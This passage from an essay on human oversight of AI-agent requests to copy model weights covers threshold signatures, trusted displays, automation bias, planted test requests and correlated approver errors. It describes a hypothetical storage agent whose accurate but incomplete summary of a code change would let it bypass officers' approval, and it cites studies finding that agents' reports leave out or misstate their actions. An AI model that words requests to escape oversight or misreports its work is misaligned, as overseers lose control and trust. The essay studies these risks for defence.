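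An expiry time limits how long anyone can wait before using a signed message. The signature check doesn't take the time into account, so the expiry time has to be part of the signed message, and the program that executes the message has to enforce it. The display must show the expiry time too, or an attacker could set it ten years ahead without the signers noticing. The message should also contain a number that the program accepts only once, or someone could repeat the action until the message expires.

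An approval with no expiry time can be difficult to withdraw. Changing Drift's council happened to cancel the first set of approvals. If a FROST group replaces its key shares but keeps its public key, the replacement doesn't cancel earlier approvals.

BlockSec and Crowell & Moring also recommend a mandatory delay between approval and execution, which Crowell & Moring suggest could last 24, 48 or 72 hours. The delay gives other people time to examine the exact message that will run, but it helps only if somebody does so with software the attackers don't control. The program should start the delay when it receives the complete signature, because an attacker could put a false earlier date in the message.

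A delay would have given Drift a chance to stop the takeover, and few exchanges need to change their administrator within minutes. An expiry time on the signatures would have made the Drift attack harder, but it offers little protection against thieves who can use the signatures at once.

### Trusted displays

Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue in *Robust WYSIWYS* that signing on a general-purpose computer is in principle untrustworthy, because it is extremely difficult to tell whether anyone has tampered with the machine. Their solution applies directly only to plain text.

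The usual remedy is a trusted display, a screen whose content an attacker on the signer's computer can't alter or imitate. Hardware wallets, devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, have one. A compromised laptop can still send the wallet a harmful message, but it can't change what the wallet shows about it.

The wallet must also be able to interpret the message. According to Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today*, hardware wallets can decode only the simplest transactions unless someone supplies extra information. The manufacturer Ledger lets developers write an add-on for each service, but in June 2025 fewer than 200 existed. For anything else, the wallet may show a hash or raw data, and the owner has to approve the transaction without understanding it, which is called blind signing.

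An officer who sees a hash of 64 random-looking digits can't tell whether it stands for a backup or for the theft of the weights. In principle the hash distinguishes the action from others, because two messages practically never have the same hash, but the display also has to let her recognize the action.

Many approval devices have no trusted display. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that under WebAuthn, the standard for passkeys, a device signs a challenge without displaying it, so the user sees only what the web page shows. If the officers approve requests this way, a compromised page can misrepresent the request even when each signature needs a fingerprint. An app on the phone could show the message, so that an attacker would have to compromise the phone as well as the laptop, but the phone is still a general-purpose computer that can be compromised.

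### Readable messages

Ethereum developers have written two standards to help wallets show what a message means. The older one, EIP-712, requires an application to send a wallet the data and the name of each field. The wallet can then show a recipient, an amount and a type of operation instead of a hash.

Bybit's wallet already used the EIP-712 signing standard. But one field can contain an encoded instruction for another program, and the standard gives the wallet no way to decode it. The wallet can therefore label the field "data" correctly and still display its contents as characters the signer can't read.

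The newer standard, ERC-7730, adds a description file for each program that tells the wallet how to turn the fields into words. In Trail of Bits' example, a set of numbers with up to 18 digits becomes an offer to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 USDC before a certain date. The file applies only to a program at a particular address, which matters because names are easy to imitate. The Bybit thieves' instruction had the name and format of an ordinary token transfer, but it changed the wallet's program instead of transferring tokens.

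When Trail of Bits wrote its guide, a program's developers submitted its description file and Ledger's security team reviewed it, with plans for a foundation to take over the registry. Trail of Bits's claim that a compromised workstation can't alter the transaction without altering its description is true only if the file is accurate and complete. A mistaken file would mislead everyone whose wallet uses it.

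The Bybit thieves would not have needed to submit a false file either. Their program would have had no file, and a wallet that shows raw data when a file is missing would have left the signers in much the same position as before. A wallet that blocks any request it can't describe would have stopped the thieves. Ordinary cryptocurrency users would find this rule frustrating because many programs lack descriptions, but a company whose officers approve only a few kinds of request can adopt it.

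Rivas and colleagues also suggest making the wallet simpler. If Bybit's wallet had been able to send only ether and tokens, it would not have accepted an instruction to replace its own program, whatever the signers saw on their screens. This seems the most dependable remedy for a quorum with a narrow job, since it doesn't rely on anybody noticing a suspicious field.

### Checking on a second machine

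Signers can also recompute the message independently. After the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits recommended calculating the transaction's hash with a script on a separate, secure computer and comparing it with the hash on the hardware wallet. A Bybit signer who copied the routine transfer from the website and hashed it elsewhere would have got a hash that didn't match the message on her device. Trail of Bits assumes that the signers had no such check, but acknowledges that this is partly extrapolation.

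A matching hash shows only that the two machines have the same message. If the second computer downloads the thieves' message from the compromised service, the hashes will still match. So the signer also has to decode the message on the second computer and check that it describes the action she intends.

A signer should compare the entire hash. Suppose it has 64 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values, and she checks only the first four and the last four. A random message then has a 1 in 16^8 chance of passing, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. If an attacker can vary some field of the message without affecting the action, he can try billions of versions until one passes. Ordinary graphics cards can do this quickly, but finding a match for all 64 digits is infeasible.

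In its guide to ERC-7730, Trail of Bits calls this kind of checking unrealistic for ordinary users because it takes several minutes per transaction. A company that rarely copies its model weights can spare that time. An officer who finds a mismatch must also warn her colleagues, because any three of the other four can still sign without her.

### The European payment rule

According to Kodathala and colleagues' summary, European payment law already requires that the payer in a remote payment see the amount and the payee, and that the code approving the payment be tied to both. The code becomes invalid if either changes, so a thief who intercepts a code for paying a bookshop 40 euros can't use it to send himself 4,000.

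The rule works well for ordinary payments because the amount and the payee describe nearly everything that matters about them. They describe other actions less fully. The message that cost Bybit about $1.5 billion looked like a transfer of zero tokens. The zero amount might have alerted signers who expected a large transfer, but they couldn't tell from it how much they could lose.

The same principle has to cover every field in an AI agent's request that can change its effect. If an agent emails a report to the right person but adds a hidden recipient, a code tied only to the report and the intended recipient doesn't protect against the addition.

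### Displaying the request to copy the weights

The storage agent's request identifies the model exactly, by the hash of its weights, but no officer will recognize the hash. The agent also writes a description, such as "Archive an old test model to backup storage". Officers who rely on the description are approving the agent's account of the request, which won't match the request itself if the agent looked up the wrong hash.

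A better display would ignore the agent's description and work from the fields that the officers' keys will sign:

| Field | What the message contains | What the officer should read |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A hash of 64 hexadecimal digits | The company's most capable model, complete weights |
| Destination | A machine's public key | A machine outside the cluster, not on the approved list |
| Copy option | 1 | The copy stays there until someone deletes it |
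| Expiry | 1796148000 | December 1, 2026, 18:00 UTC |

To fill in the first row, the company needs a register that links hashes to models. The people responsible for a new model could add its entry and sign it, and the officers' devices could check that signature. The device should refuse the request if the hash isn't in the register. Otherwise the agent could, deliberately or not, get around the register by compressing the weights, which produces a file that has an unknown hash but is just as valuable to a thief.

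The destination also needs to be specified carefully, because a network address can point to one machine when the officers sign and another when the transfer starts. Identifying the machine by its public key avoids this problem if the release program encrypts the weights so that only the matching secret key can decrypt them.

The officers may still want to know why the agent proposed the transfer. Kodathala and colleagues' design keeps the agent's explanation out of the signed data and displays it in a separate area marked as untrusted. In their test, 15 language models acted as approvers, and trusted rendering raised the rate at which they caught bad requests from 30% to 98%. This result is not evidence about how people would perform.

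The agent must not be able to change the register, the list of known machines or the software that produces the display. This is easy to overlook, because an agent that manages the company's storage may also manage the disks that hold all three. Signed entries prevent the agent from inventing a new model name, but it could still restore last month's list of known machines, whose signatures would still be valid, so the officers' devices should also check that they have the current version.

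## Whether the signers understood the action

A trusted display can accurately show an officer that she is about to send the company's most capable model to a machine outside the cluster. She may still not understand that whoever controls that machine could run the model without the company's safeguards, or that nobody could take the copy back.

### What an officer has to understand

A workable test of the substantial understanding that Faden and Beauchamp require is whether an officer, before signing, could explain these things in her own words:

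- what the action will do, including what it will let other people or programs do afterward
- the main ways it could cause harm
- whether anyone can undo it
- what will happen if she refuses

Suppose the destination belongs to an outside auditor. An officer who understands the request could say that the auditor's staff will be able to run the model, that a thief who broke into their machine could too, that the company can't ensure that every copy is deleted, and that refusing would delay the audit by a week. People easily forget to consider what refusing would do. An officer who understands the transfer still misunderstands her choice if she wrongly believes that refusing will take the company's service offline.

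An officer can receive a full briefing without understanding it, so a record that she opened the file shows only that she had the chance to. She can understand the transfer without knowing how a model's weights produce its answers, just as a patient can understand what it means to lose a leg without knowing how to amputate one. Understanding also doesn't imply agreement. The officer who understands a transfer best may refuse to sign, while another may readily agree to something she couldn't describe.

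### A truthful summary of a code change

Suppose the storage agent proposes a change to the release program with this summary: "Transfers to machines marked as internal in the storage settings will no longer need officers' signatures. This will speed up routine backups." Both sentences are true, but the agent can edit the storage settings. After the change, it can mark any machine as internal and copy the weights there without asking anyone.

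An officer who reads the summary and doesn't know who can edit the settings can't tell what the change permits. She therefore doesn't understand it well enough to authorize it, even though her display was accurate and the agent told her nothing false. She could understand it without reading the code if the summary included one more sentence: "After this change, the storage agent will be able to copy the weights without your approval."

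Real approval prompts have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

The missing fact may also be something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the prompt is accurate, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

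Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and answered 57% of the comprehension questions correctly. Adding the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%. When the interface also plainly stated the combined effect of the relevant steps, unsafe approvals fell to 24% and comprehension rose to 82%. The last improvement is uncertain because the margin of error includes no effect. The benefit of showing people the relevant facts at all is much clearer, but even with the best interface, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

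### Automation bias

People often rely on a machine's output even when they have evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

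Training people about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of such training each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73% on average, while the other half, whose recommendations had no planted errors, scored 85%. But the trial had no group without recommendations, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

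Experts doing familiar work sometimes resist bad advice much better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, software wrongly marked aneurysms on healthy scans. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Those 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found weaker automation bias, or none, in studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field.

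An officer's experience with the kind of request she is given therefore matters more than her seniority. A finance director may be an expert on payments but resemble an inexperienced radiologist when she looks at a change to the release program. She also can't easily check such a change herself. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

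### How often people approve agents' requests

Much of the data on approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, the agent asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

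Experienced users often stop reviewing individual requests. The Decoder reported Anthropic measurements from early 2026 showing that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval can also come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

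A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A reviewer who reads everything and rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random has the same rate, but on average approves about 29 of the harmful ones. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

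Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. This shows that users can be critical, but they reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another approach, and most of those reasons are unrelated to danger.

Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The decline may reflect fatigue, or it may reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command and those who got through 50 prompts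 may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic ran the study to support replacing these requests with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since a user might welcome an unrequested offer to confirm a flight. Participants did distinguish between actions: 88% allowed the flight confirmation,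 while 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was traveling.

| Experiment | Participants | Bad requests | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 86% |

People did worst in the experiments where bad requests were rarest, which may be because people stop looking for something they hardly ever find. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. If it is true, the AI company's officers could easily miss a harmful request, since they may sign for years without seeing one. But weight transfers are rare, so the officers don't face dozens of prompts a day, and the company can keep it that way by sending them only requests that need their judgment.

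Asking officers whether they paid attention won't establish whether they understood the action. In Yan's experiment, participants who first wrote their own rules for the assistant blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who decided on every action, but felt no less in control. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed a mistake when a test visibly failed, but when the tests passed despite a mistake, they often missed it and remained highly confident, in some cases after checking things that couldn't have revealed it. A checkbox labeled "I have reviewed and understood this request" would therefore mostly record how confident an officer feels.

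### Signing on trust

It may seem unreasonable to expect officers to understand everything they sign, since experts constantly rely on one another. A surgeon operates based on a pathologist's report, and a chief executive signs accounts she couldn't have prepared. If authorization required people to redo all the analysis behind a decision, nobody could authorize anything complicated.

The four-part standard allows a signer to rely on an expert's explanation. If a security engineer tells an officer that the code change would let the storage agent bypass her, she can understand the change without having analyzed it herself. But she can't sign just because he said it was fine. That would leave him to judge the consequences as well, when the company asked for her decision.

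Relying on someone's analysis is reasonable if he knows the subject and examined the actual request rather than a description of it. He shouldn't gain from the request's approval, and he should have to answer for his mistakes. His record should include difficult cases whose outcome somebody later checked, because a hundred correct reports on routine backups are little evidence that he can judge an unusual transfer. The officer also needs to know what he didn't examine. If he checked only that the new code runs without errors, she can't learn from his report who will be able to copy the weights.

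An AI agent that analyzes its own request fails some of these tests even when it is honest and competent. Suppose it picks the wrong model in 2% of its requests. An engineer who looks up each model separately and catches nine errors in ten would reduce that to 0.2%. The agent's own explanation would leave it at 2%, because the mistake that put the wrong model in the request would also put the wrong model in the explanation. (If the agent has some goal of its own, it may also choose its words to get the request approved.)

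Agents' reports also leave out most of the agents' actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. A report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, since a summary needn't list every file the agent opened. However, the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader couldn't use the level of detail to identify those sessions. The more an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

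Anthropic gives its automated reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. When Anthropic added those explanations and the results of the commands, the reviewer did worse on a test set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The officers' company could similarly show them the request and an independent analysis before the agent's reasons.

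The independent analysis could come partly from other AI systems. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colored rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three models of different families, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and models from different developers can still make the same mistake. But the result suggests that a second opinion helps people decide what to check more closely.

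### Written reasons and questions

The easiest way to collect evidence of understanding is to ask each officer for a short written reason. A specific reason, such as "The auditor needs a copy by Friday and will keep it on a machine without an internet connection," shows what the officer believed, and someone can check whether it was true. "Approved as discussed" provides no such evidence. If an officer mistakenly writes that the transfer is a backup, someone may catch the error before the weights are sent.

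The officers' reasons can't all go into the signed message, because a threshold signature requires every signer to sign the same message. Each officer would have to sign her own reason with a separate key. Even then, she might have copied the agent's explanation or asked an AI assistant to write something plausible.

It is harder to answer questions about an action without thinking than to approve it without thinking. Before signing, a device could require the officer to answer who will be able to run the model after the transfer, or whether the company could delete the copy. Someone other than the requesting agent should write the questions, and the answers shouldn't appear word for word on the screen. The device should also record wrong answers, because an officer who gets three attempts at a question with four choices can pass 75% of the time by guessing a different answer each time.

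Correct answers don't guarantee a good decision. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the people who scored highest on comprehension still approved some unsafe requests. The company would learn that an officer knew certain facts, but not whether she would have acted on them.

### Planted requests

The company can find out how officers act by sending them requests they ought to refuse. Airports test security screeners this way. Software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test.

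Suppose an officer refuses all 30 planted requests over some period. If her true miss rate is p, her chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^30. At a miss rate of 9.5%, that is

0.905^30 ≈ 0.05.

The company can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below about 10%, because with any higher rate she would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score on 30 tests. After a perfect score, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, which here is 3/30, or 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would need a perfect score on about 300 tests. A single miss in 30 raises it to about 15%.

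A quorum that signs rarely would need years to run this many tests. At one planted request a month, 30 take two and a half years and 300 take 25, and the calculation assumes that the officer's attention stays the same throughout. The company could test more often, but if nearly every request is a test, officers may start to refuse anything unusual. An officer who refuses everything also gets a perfect score, so the company has to track how many legitimate requests she approves. Pooling the officers' results doesn't help much. If all five score perfectly on 60 tests each, the company has 300 successes, but the limit for any one officer is still about 5%.

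Planted requests also create a security problem, because if three officers approve one, they produce a valid signature on a harmful message. In Anthropic's experiment, approving the planted command never ran it, because the vendor had changed only the text on the screen. The officers' company can't copy that method without making its devices able to display one message and sign another, which is how the Bybit thieves deceived their victims. Sending each planted request to only two officers would be safer, because it couldn't reach the threshold. The destination could also be a public key whose secret key the security team has destroyed, so that nobody could decrypt the copy.

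The 10% and 1% limits apply only to requests like the planted ones, and real harmful requests may be harder to spot. The people who plant requests can include only dangers they have thought of, and they may choose obvious ones so that nobody can dispute the score. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best interface approved 7 of 40 unsafe requests whose problem was visible in the request itself, and 7 of 30 whose problem depended on several earlier steps. Those groups are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. An officer who has refused 300 transfers to unknown machines might still approve the storage agent's code change, because its summary mentions only internal machines and faster backups.

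## Whether the signers judged independently

The AI company asks for three signatures so that one officer can catch another's mistake. Testing the officers one at a time shows how often each approves a harmful request, but not whether they approve the same ones. If they do, requiring three signatures blocks no more harmful requests than requiring one.

### What independence means

Two decisions are statistically independent if knowing one of them is no help in guessing the other. The company shouldn't want this. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and each of two officers judges 90% of requests correctly. Each officer then approves half of the requests, so if their decisions were statistically independent, they would both approve a quarter. But if they look at the facts and make their mistakes separately, they both approve

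0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41,

or 41%. Decisions with no connection at all would suggest that at least one officer wasn't reading the requests.

The company needs the officers' judgments to be independent given the facts, meaning that the second officer is no more likely to approve a harmful request if the first approved it than if the first rejected it. Each officer approves 10% of harmful requests, so under independence both approve 10% of 10%, or 1%, and requiring the second signature makes wrong approvals ten times rarer. If the second officer approved exactly the same harmful requests as the first, both would approve 10%.

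Signers can make mistakes independently and still be poor at catching errors. An officer who decides by tossing a coin makes her mistakes independently of everyone else, but she approves about half of the harmful requests and blocks about half of the good ones. A second signature is a good check on error only if both officers base their decisions on the facts and their decisions are otherwise unrelated.

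Whether an officer made up her own mind depends on how she reached her decision. Two officers can each think hard about a request, alone, and both get it wrong because they read the same misleading briefing. An officer who always follows her husband's advice hasn't made up her own mind, but her mistakes may be unrelated to her colleagues' if he has never met them. The company should still want officers who think for themselves, because this usually helps to keep their mistakes separate and because the rule requires three officers' assessments, and her husband isn't an officer.

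### A common cause

Suppose each of the five officers wrongly approves a harmful request with probability 0.1, independently of the others. At least three of them do so with probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. The quorum is more than ten times as reliable as one officer.

Now add a common cause, a single fact that leads several signers into the same error, as when one altered web page misled the Bybit signers. If it misleads all five officers 5% of the time, and they err independently otherwise, the quorum approves a harmful request with probability

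0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8%. The company might respond by appointing four more officers and requiring five signatures out of nine. That works very well against independent errors and hardly at all against the common cause:

| How often something misleads everyone | 3-of-5 quorum wrongly approves | 5-of-9 quorum wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1% of the time | 1.8% | 1.1% |
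| 5% of the time | 5.8% | 5.1% |

The company would gain far more by making the common cause rarer than by adding officers.

A company can't discover the problem from its officers' individual scores. In the common-cause example, each officer errs 14.5% of the time overall, so part of the increase in quorum failures comes from the officers' higher error rate. But if each officer errs 10% of the time, including the 5% when something misleads everyone, the 3-of-5 quorum still fails 5.1% of the time. Two companies could therefore have officers with identical scores while one company's quorum fails six times as often as the other's.

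### Shared mistakes without contact

People can make the same mistakes even when all they share is the problem. The classic evidence comes from software, where engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for an imaginary system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs.

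Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent faults would have produced far fewer shared failures, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Different students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

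Officers can do the same. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognize, and each officer misses 5% of those. The other 10% are hard, like the code change whose summary mentions only internal machines, and each officer misses 55% of them. Overall, she misses

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10,

the same 10% as before. The officers never talk, read different briefings and make up their own minds. Yet three or more of the five approve a harmful request 6.0% of the time instead of 0.9%, nearly always because it was a hard one.

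So the officers need different kinds of knowledge as well as separation, so that a request that is hard for one to judge is easy for another. A company with five finance directors would do well to replace two of them with an engineer who knows the storage system and a lawyer who knows the auditor's contract.

### Formulas for a second checker

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have to put a number on this problem whenever one worker checks another. Their best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), comes from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann wrote in 1983. It defines five levels of dependence between one task and the next, whether the same person does both or not. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP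 Using Experimental Data*, restate the five formulas. In them, k is the probability that the second person fails if the tasks are independent, and each formula gives the probability that the second person fails when the first has already failed. With k at 0.1, and a first officer who also errs 10% of the time, they give:

| Dependence | Formula | Second officer errs if the first did | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
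| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and certain failure, with certain failure weighted at 5% under low dependence, about 14% under moderate and 50% under high. This limits how much a better second officer can help. Even if k falls to 0.001, she still repeats the first officer's mistake about 5% of the time under low dependence and half the time under high dependence.

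The weights are guesses. Yang and Park point out that they had no documented basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their first estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures, and the same student performed both actions, so the estimates provide little evidence about a second person. The table illustrates how quickly the benefit of a second signature shrinks, but it can't predict how often two particular officers will fail.

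In principle the company could measure its own officers. In Yang and Park's formula, w is the number of trials in which the first action failed, m is the number in which both did, and the degree of dependence, as a fraction, is

(m − w·k) / (w·(1 − k)).

Suppose the company sends 200 planted requests to the same two officers. The first wrongly approves 20 of them, and the second wrongly approves 8 of those 20. If the second officer's error rate is 10%, the degree of dependence is (8 − 2)/(20 × 0.9), or one third, which lies between moderate and high. But at one planted request a month, the test would take almost 17 years, so the company has to judge the degree of dependence from how the officers work.

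### When one mistake leads to another

In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a simpler method that borrowed THERP's levels, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that dependence between larger tasks comes from a shared mindset. The next error is more likely if an operator misunderstands the situation, but not if he understands it and merely presses the wrong button. For the officers, a colleague who touches "approve" by accident is therefore less worrying than one who approves because she believes the auditor still works for the company, since her colleagues may well believe it too.

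Whaley and Kelly say that neither time nor new people guarantee independence, because an organization's culture can give different crews the same wrong idea. A mindset breaks when people get information they can't explain away. Their example is a leak at a nuclear plant that was shut down. A relief valve opened, and about 2,000 gallons of coolant drained away in the 17 minutes before operators stopped the leak. In the analysis of what might have happened, the operators don't believe their instruments when they show the coolant level falling. The pumps then start to fail and set off alarms, which would force the operators to think again. Whaley and Kelly therefore rate the operators' next action as independent of the first mistake.

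The officers' quorum has no such alarm. If the first officer accepts the storage agent's account of the transfer, the second officer reviews the same account without any new information. The company has to provide that information itself, for example by having the second officer telephone the auditor.

Whaley and Kelly also explain a SPAR-H rule for people who check an operator's work over his shoulder. The rule assigns at least moderate dependence to the second checker and at least high dependence to later ones, unless there is a compelling reason to go lower. Dependence is likely if the checker and the operator know and trust each other and the checker doesn't have to fill in a form. Suppose three officers sign in turn, and each would wrongly approve with probability 0.1 when judging alone. With moderate dependence for the second and high dependence for the third, the probability that all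 three wrongly approve is 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55, or about 1.3%. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.1%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for asking several people goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group votes on a question with one right answer, that each voter is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent given the facts. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. For voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

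If p is below one half, adding independent signers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. On the hard requests from the earlier example, each officer is right 45% of the time. A majority of 5 approves 59% of those harmful requests, and a majority of 101 would approve about 84%.

For the mixture of easy and hard requests, one officer alone approves 10% of all harmful requests, and a 3-of-5 quorum approves 6.0%. But a majority of thousands of officers would refuse almost every easy harmful request and approve almost every hard one, which brings the failure rate back up to 10%. This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, because its conclusion of near certainty depends on errors being independent across the whole mixture, and the officers' errors are independent only for a given request.

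A stricter threshold helps with hard requests. If the company required four of the five signatures, the failure rate in this example would fall from 6.0% to 2.6%, because some officers notice the problem, but any two officers could then block a legitimate transfer. Even requiring all five signatures doesn't help when the same cause misleads every officer.

### Crews and machines

Officers who review an AI agent's requests may also make the same mistakes because they all receive the same machine's advice. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied whether a second person protects against automation bias. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

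In one study, 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 students alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when something needed a response and which button to press. They also had gauges and a map, and they knew that these were always accurate and that the aid wasn't. During the flights the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count.

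The aid itself caused much of the trouble. In a related experiment in the same report, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students who had never had it.

Telling people that they *must* check the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce errors, and neither did putting "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained automation bias helped a little. Students who had it followed 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

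The pairs weren't much like a quorum, because they shared one screen, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot had to solve arithmetic problems at the same time. The setup was closer to five officers gathered around one laptop than to five officers with separate devices, but gathering around a laptop is a common way to approve things. With 48 pairs, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

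### Leaving the work to others

Sharing a task can also make each person try less hard. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who shared the job. Those who shared it and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures. Even with their findings combined, the team did no better than one person alone. When people expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the team did better.

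In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, made this part of a wider argument about proposals to add guards at nuclear sites. He argued that extra guards can all fail through the same error, that each may leave the work to the others, and that the organization may take greater risks because it feels safer. At the AI company, the engineers who run the storage agent might stop testing its requests because three officers will look at them anyway.

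When officers review requests less carefully, the quorum fails more often, even if their errors stay independent. Suppose an officer who works alone misses 10% of harmful requests, but skims and misses 20% when she has four colleagues to rely on. If all five do this, the quorum fails 5.8% of the time instead of 0.9%, as often as it did with the common cause. If each missed 25%, the quorum would fail slightly more often than one careful officer working alone.

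*Redundant Automation Monitoring* suggests an inexpensive remedy. The company can score each officer separately on planted requests and tell her how she did. Since a combined signature doesn't show who signed, the company needs its own record of each officer's decision.

### Double-checking medication

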